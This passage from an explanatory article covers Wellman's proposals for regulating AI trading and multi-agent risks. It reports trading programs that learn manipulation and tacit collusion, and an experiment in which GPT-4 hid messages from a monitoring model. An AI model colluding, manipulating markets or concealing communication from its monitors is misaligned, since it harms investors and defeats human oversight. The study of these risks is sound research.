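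Three months later Warner and Senator John Kennedy introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act. It would have made those who deploy an AI model answerable for the model's breaches of securities law. In a case like the benchmark experiment, liability would then depend mainly on who deployed the program rather than on what anyone intended. The bill would also have provided for higher penalties and required the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of the main financial regulators, to look for gaps in existing rules. The Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

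Any rule of this kind must specify whether precautions excuse a firm. If they do not, the firm is liable for every manipulation its program learns, however carefully it tested. This gives the firm the strongest reason to test and places liability on the party that profits from the program. It could also keep smaller firms from using AI at all, a danger Gorfine raised about broad rules in general. If precautions do excuse the firm, regulators must judge whether its testing was good enough. That would probably be difficult if Wellman is right that learned manipulation is hard to prevent and that regulators lag behind the industry technically.

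It must also be clear who is responsible. This is easy when a trading firm writes and runs its own program. But when one company trains a model, another adapts it for trading and a third runs it, the "deployer" is the third company, which may understand the program least.

### Collusion without an agreement

Programs that do harm together are a harder test for Wellman's position. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their simulated speculators all have private information about what an asset is worth. If they compete, each trades heavily on the information, the price soon reflects it, and profits shrink. If they all trade less, the price reveals less and they all earn more, but each has an incentive to trade more than the others.

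The researchers had programs trade using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a score for every action in every situation, updates the score after seeing the result, and usually picks the highest-scoring action. The programs did not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still learned to hold back in their trading, and earned more than they would have under competition.

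Dou (2025) attributes this to two mechanisms. In one, the programs learn something close to a threat. They trade cautiously as long as prices suggest that the others are too, and trade aggressively for a while after a price move that suggests another program has stopped being cautious. This works best when there is little random trading, because the programs must be able to tell from prices what the others did.

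The other mechanism is a shared error in learning. Suppose aggressive trading is profitable on average but sometimes brings a large loss because of random trading by others. After one such unlucky loss, a program lowers its score for aggressive trading and stops trying it, so it never gets the results that would correct the score. An unusually large gain distorts the score only briefly, because the program repeats the action and the score falls back. Programs with the same bias all become more cautious, and their profits rise as they would if the programs had colluded.

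Both mechanisms make the market less liquid and prices less informative. Dou called the study a proof of concept, and real markets contain many more kinds of trader than the model does. Still, the three economists note that the SEC has already approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning.

Their results support Wellman's claim that harmful strategies can emerge from a profit objective alone, and extend it from one program to several. They also show a limit to his remedy. WKAR (2025), a public radio station in Michigan, reported that humans who colluded as the programs did in the experiment would be breaking the law, which is true if they agreed to do it. American antitrust law on collusion requires an agreement, and traders who each hold back because it is profitable, without any understanding between them, generally do not break it. This gap in the law existed before AI,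 but programs widen it because they can reach and sustain results that people usually could not without talking to each other.

Making deployers responsible solves the benchmark case, where one firm ran the program whose trades caused the harm. In the collusion case, every firm could accept full responsibility for its own program and still not be liable, since trading cautiously is lawful. Regulators would have to test programs together, or prohibit the outcome whatever its cause. A prohibition might deter firms from using programs that learn to threaten each other, but a firm whose program merely learned badly may not know that anything is wrong. Wellman's older proposal for batch auctions would not obviously help either. In the model, all orders in a round already trade at a single price, much as in a batch auction, and the programs still learn to collude.

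## General-purpose agents and the risks of many AIs interacting, since 2023

The trading programs in Wellman's experiments could affect a market only by sending orders, and he thinks this narrow interface is one reason finance automated so early. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, remove this restriction. General-purpose AI agents, which are built on these models, can take on many kinds of task and act wherever people communicate in words, even if nobody has designed an interface for them.

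In an interview with Hyperbots, Wellman gave the example of a program that phones a dealer and negotiates the price of a bond. He said this would be hard to do reliably but would have been "a wild dream" a few years earlier. A firm could keep its existing algorithm to choose trades and use the language model only to talk to people. In Trading Tomorrow's podcast *AI Regulation and the Finance Industry* (2024), he said this could bring algorithms into markets that are not yet fully electronic. He had also told the Senate Banking Committee that such programs could base trades on huge amounts of human writing and could question people to obtain unpublished information.

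Agents have since traded this way on a small scale. In *Project Deal*, an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agents advertised employees' belongings on the office messaging system, haggled and closed deals without human intervention. The employees then met to swap the items.

Regulators can search an exchange's order records for spoofing, but phone calls and chats leave no such record. Wellman's proposals for language agents therefore deal mostly with the agent and its owner, whereas batch auctions change the rules of the market.

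### An advantage for firms with the most data

Wellman told the senators that the most capable models are trained on enormous datasets, so only organisations that hold such data can build them. In trading, even a small advantage is valuable. He told Hyperbots that an algorithm that is reliably right 55% of the time can make unlimited money. If it makes a hundred even bets of $1, it wins 55 and loses 45, for a profit of $10, and it can repeat this thousands of times. Real profits are limited because trading costs money and large orders move the price, but data that raised a firm's accuracy from 50% to 55% would still turn a worthless strategy into a profitable one.

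Wellman's main worry is firms trading on private information they collected for some other purpose. On the podcast he said society should consider whether to allow this, and whether to regulate it. American insider-trading law would not settle every case, because it generally requires a breach of duty, and a company may be entitled to use data it gathered lawfully.

He also sees AI spreading advantages more widely. At the hearing he agreed with Daniel Gorfine, a former Commodity Futures Trading Commission official, that digital advisers give ordinary investors advice that once cost tens of thousands of dollars. Wellman did not predict which effect would be stronger.

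### Disclosure, tracing and certification

Senator John Kennedy asked whether consumers have a right to know that they are talking to a robot, and whether they should also know who owns it. Wellman said yes to both. He said people should know the owner because, as a general principle, they should know whose interest any party they deal with represents. In practice, an agent would identify itself as an AI at the start of a conversation and name the company it works for. The other witnesses broadly agreed that people should know when they are talking to an AI, although Gorfine said it depended somewhat on how AI is defined and used.

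Wellman presented disclosure of AI use as a way to reduce fraud. Criminals would ignore the rule, so it would directly affect mainly lawful companies, whose chatbots might otherwise pass for impartial advisers. It could still help against criminals if hiding the use of AI were itself an offence, because prosecutors would not have to prove that a particular statement was false.

Tracing an agent to its owner would help investigators after something goes wrong. Wellman told Hyperbots that regulators may need clearer definitions of ownership to establish whom an algorithm acts for. He did not describe a mechanism, but one option is a registered identifier that links each agent to a person or company. Investors would not want rivals to see the identifier, since it would reveal who was buying, and Wellman suggested disclosure to other parties only "in some cases". His principle that deployers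 should answer for their agents depends on being able to trace each agent to its owner.

His third proposal, independent testing, came up when Senator Tina Smith asked how a company that scores prospective tenants could show that its program was accurate if nobody could see how it reached its scores. Wellman replied that there is no general way to guarantee an AI model. He wanted third parties to certify models before use or audit them afterwards. Government would set the standards and keep evaluating the models, since the technology and the data change.

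Wellman told Hyperbots that he hoped a market for testing tools would develop by itself, and that regulation could create demand for them because companies have to comply. But he conceded that a certifier, like a financial auditor, has to rely on information from the company, which limits how reliable a certificate can be. Direct access to the model would help, but the certifier still would not know what data the company will feed it later. Companies that choose and pay their certifiers can also look for lenient ones.

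Wellman thinks finance may lead the way in regulating AI because financial firms already expect to follow rules and have large compliance departments. He adds that lawmakers might not get the rules right at first. His argument about finance is weaker for general-purpose agents, because people without compliance departments can also use them to negotiate or trade.

### Acting before a risk materialises

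At the 2023 hearing, Wellman and Gorfine disagreed about when to regulate. Gorfine had advised Congress to avoid hasty rules based on hypothetical dangers, and to consider targeted rules only after identifying actual risks. When Senator Mike Rounds asked how to avoid getting regulation wrong, Gorfine warned that broad rules restrict activities that nobody meant to restrict and make it hard for small firms and community banks to adopt new technology. Wellman said that responding before a risk materialises is "sometimes essential to avoiding really terrible outcomes", and that people understand the likely dangers well enough to prepare for them.

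Gorfine replied that their views were closer than they seemed, and that the timing was "more art than science". He supported a national framework for data privacy because those risks were already clear, and he agreed that high-frequency trading had needed more controls. But he worried that small firms would not invest in a tool if they could not tell whether it was legal.

Gorfine and Wellman still disagree, mostly about how to handle risks such as learned manipulation, which researchers have demonstrated but regulators have not yet seen cause harm. Gorfine relied on firms' own controls, while Wellman wanted lawmakers to check the rules themselves.

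Wellman warns that nobody knows where AI will be in a year, but he explained on the podcast that regulators do not need a forecast. He said they should assume that AI will become more capable and prepare for the dangers they can foresee, even if some never arrive. This advice is easiest to follow with measures that help however AI develops, such as tracing agents to their owners. Gorfine's objection is stronger against bans on particular uses, which restrict people needlessly if the danger never appears.

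### Why human oversight may not last

A common safeguard is to have a person approve or watch what an AI does. In the Hyperbots interview, apparently from October 2024 judging by its web address, Wellman argued that this cannot be the lasting solution. He compared it to chess, where a person and a computer together could beat the best computer for about 15 years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Eventually the person added almost nothing. Trading firms have likewise supervised their programs less and less closely as they came to trust them.

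Next in the interview, a speaker who is almost certainly Wellman calls reliance on human oversight a crutch, saying that people become overwhelmed by what they have to watch, become too expensive, and are eventually removed. The transcript attributes this passage to the interviewer, Niyati Chhaya, but she responds to it in her next turn.

The argument is strongest for fast, numerous decisions such as trades. It is weaker for rare, high-stakes decisions, because paying someone to check them costs little relative to what is at stake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond, Wellman and colleagues, mentions American legislation that requires human oversight of nuclear strategy decisions. Lending is also slower than trading, and Melissa Koide told the same Senate hearing that her group's research had found that tools for explaining lending models depended on people who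 understood the models and their data.

Wellman expects developers to build AI tools that monitor other AIs, but he does not think this removes the danger. The monitor and the system it watches together form a larger AI, and human supervision becomes more indirect. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which such monitoring sometimes failed. Researchers told one language model to hide a message for another in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded undetected 26% of the time. The models are old and were told to hide the message, so the figure does not show how often agents would do this unprompted. Wellman concluded that AI systems will become increasingly autonomous and that building safety into them needs much more investment.

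### How agents fail together

Wellman told Hyperbots that systemic risk, the risk that a whole system fails and not just one firm or agent in it, is the most important question in financial regulation. He also said that nobody understands the effects of interacting AIs well enough.

A driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows how tests of single systems can miss these effects. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian rule of pulling left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31. A certifier who tested each model alone against its own country's rule could have passed both.

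The report has 44 authors and lists Wellman as one of twelve major contributors, below the lead author and six organisers. One case study uses his group's experiments on benchmark manipulation and spoofing. The rest may not reflect his personal views, since the report states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

The report describes three kinds of failure, including miscoordination and conflict. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to act together, as in the driving experiment. Conflict happens when agents whose goals partly differ reach an outcome that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. In a test where language models shared resources such as a fishing lake, even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

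Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, their margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations and by 9% across all markets with competition. Higher margins alone do not prove collusion, but this evidence comes from a real market, unlike the simulated evidence on trading programs.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

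- Information asymmetries: an agent knows something that others do not, which makes deception possible and can block deals that would benefit everyone.
- Network effects: errors spread from agent to agent. When GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote news articles, its rate of correct answers to questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.
- Selection pressures: training or competition can favour harmful traits, such as aggression in agents that earn rewards for beating others.
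- Destabilising dynamics: agents that react to each other can create runaway feedback, as in the Flash Crash.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make credible promises miss useful deals, while those that can may also make credible threats.
- Emergent agency: a group develops abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: networks of agents give attackers new openings. In one simulation of up to a million agents, a single malicious image was enough to start an attack that spread through routine interactions.

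Shared models are a particular danger for finance. If thousands of apparently different agents run on a few underlying models, they may all sell at once.

Research that Hammond and colleagues cite complicates Wellman and Parkes's 2015 suggestion that some auction designs may suit machines better than people. The best strategy in a second-price auction is to bid one's true value, but automated bidders can keep adjusting to one another without ever settling on it. Auction rules that work once agents have found the best strategy may therefore fail while they are still learning.

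### A market of Claude agents

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested language agents in a small market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then bargained with the other agents on each employee's behalf. Participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents had inferred their preferences.

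The agents put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their owners did. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but random guessing would get 50% right. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agents ordered about 27 correctly, compared with 22 or 23 by chance.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Telling people that they are dealing with an AI would not solve this problem. Giving agents more personal data might, but it would also strengthen the companies that hold such data, which worries Wellman.

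Anthropic then re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions, much as Wellman's group compares market rules in simulation. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than its instructions did. If the same is true when money is at stake, people with weaker models will tend to get worse deals, however carefully they instruct their agents. Wellman's suggestion of sometimes disclosing the kind of algorithm an agent uses would be more useful here than disclosing its owner, which would not reveal this disadvantage.

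The experiment provides little evidence about systemic risk. The participants were colleagues trading books they did not want, and a bad trade could not cause losses in any other market. All the agents also came from one company, whereas a real market would mix agents from rival developers.

### Rules for many agents at once

Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents in groups as well as alone. Their other governance proposals include new forms of documentation, shared infrastructure for agents, restrictions on development and deployment, and rules on liability. For agents that adapt to each other in safety-critical fields, they suggest several controls:

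1. Forced pauses when behaviour crosses a set threshold, like the halt in trading during the Flash Crash.
2. A return to earlier strategies after such a threshold.
3. Limits on how much and how often agents learn, and control over whether they update at the same time.
4. Limits on how many agents interact, possibly through a charge that works like a road-congestion fee.

Agents that deal by email or phone have no common operator to apply these controls. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose deliberately designing markets for agents, with features such as auctions to divide resources fairly. They expect that an agent economy will otherwise emerge unplanned, with few barriers between it and the human economy. Their proposal is close to Wellman's approach of changing market rules. It would again give regulators a place to intervene, but only in deals made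 inside such a market.

In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) thinks it more likely that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He asks whether someone harmed by the combined actions of many agents could reach anyone with the authority to put it right. Tracing the agents would not be enough, because it could lead to hundreds of owners whose agents all behaved properly. Hammond and colleagues also say that liability for harm that no single AI system caused needs more work.

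Experts disagree about how far these dangers need separate rules. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent feared that people would lose control of millions of agents whose combined behaviour nobody had intended. Another comment described multi-agent systems mainly as a catalyst for other risks. If so, Wellman's proposals for individual agents would also reduce much of the danger from groups. But they would not have prevented the failures in the driving experiment, where each model followed the rule it had learned.
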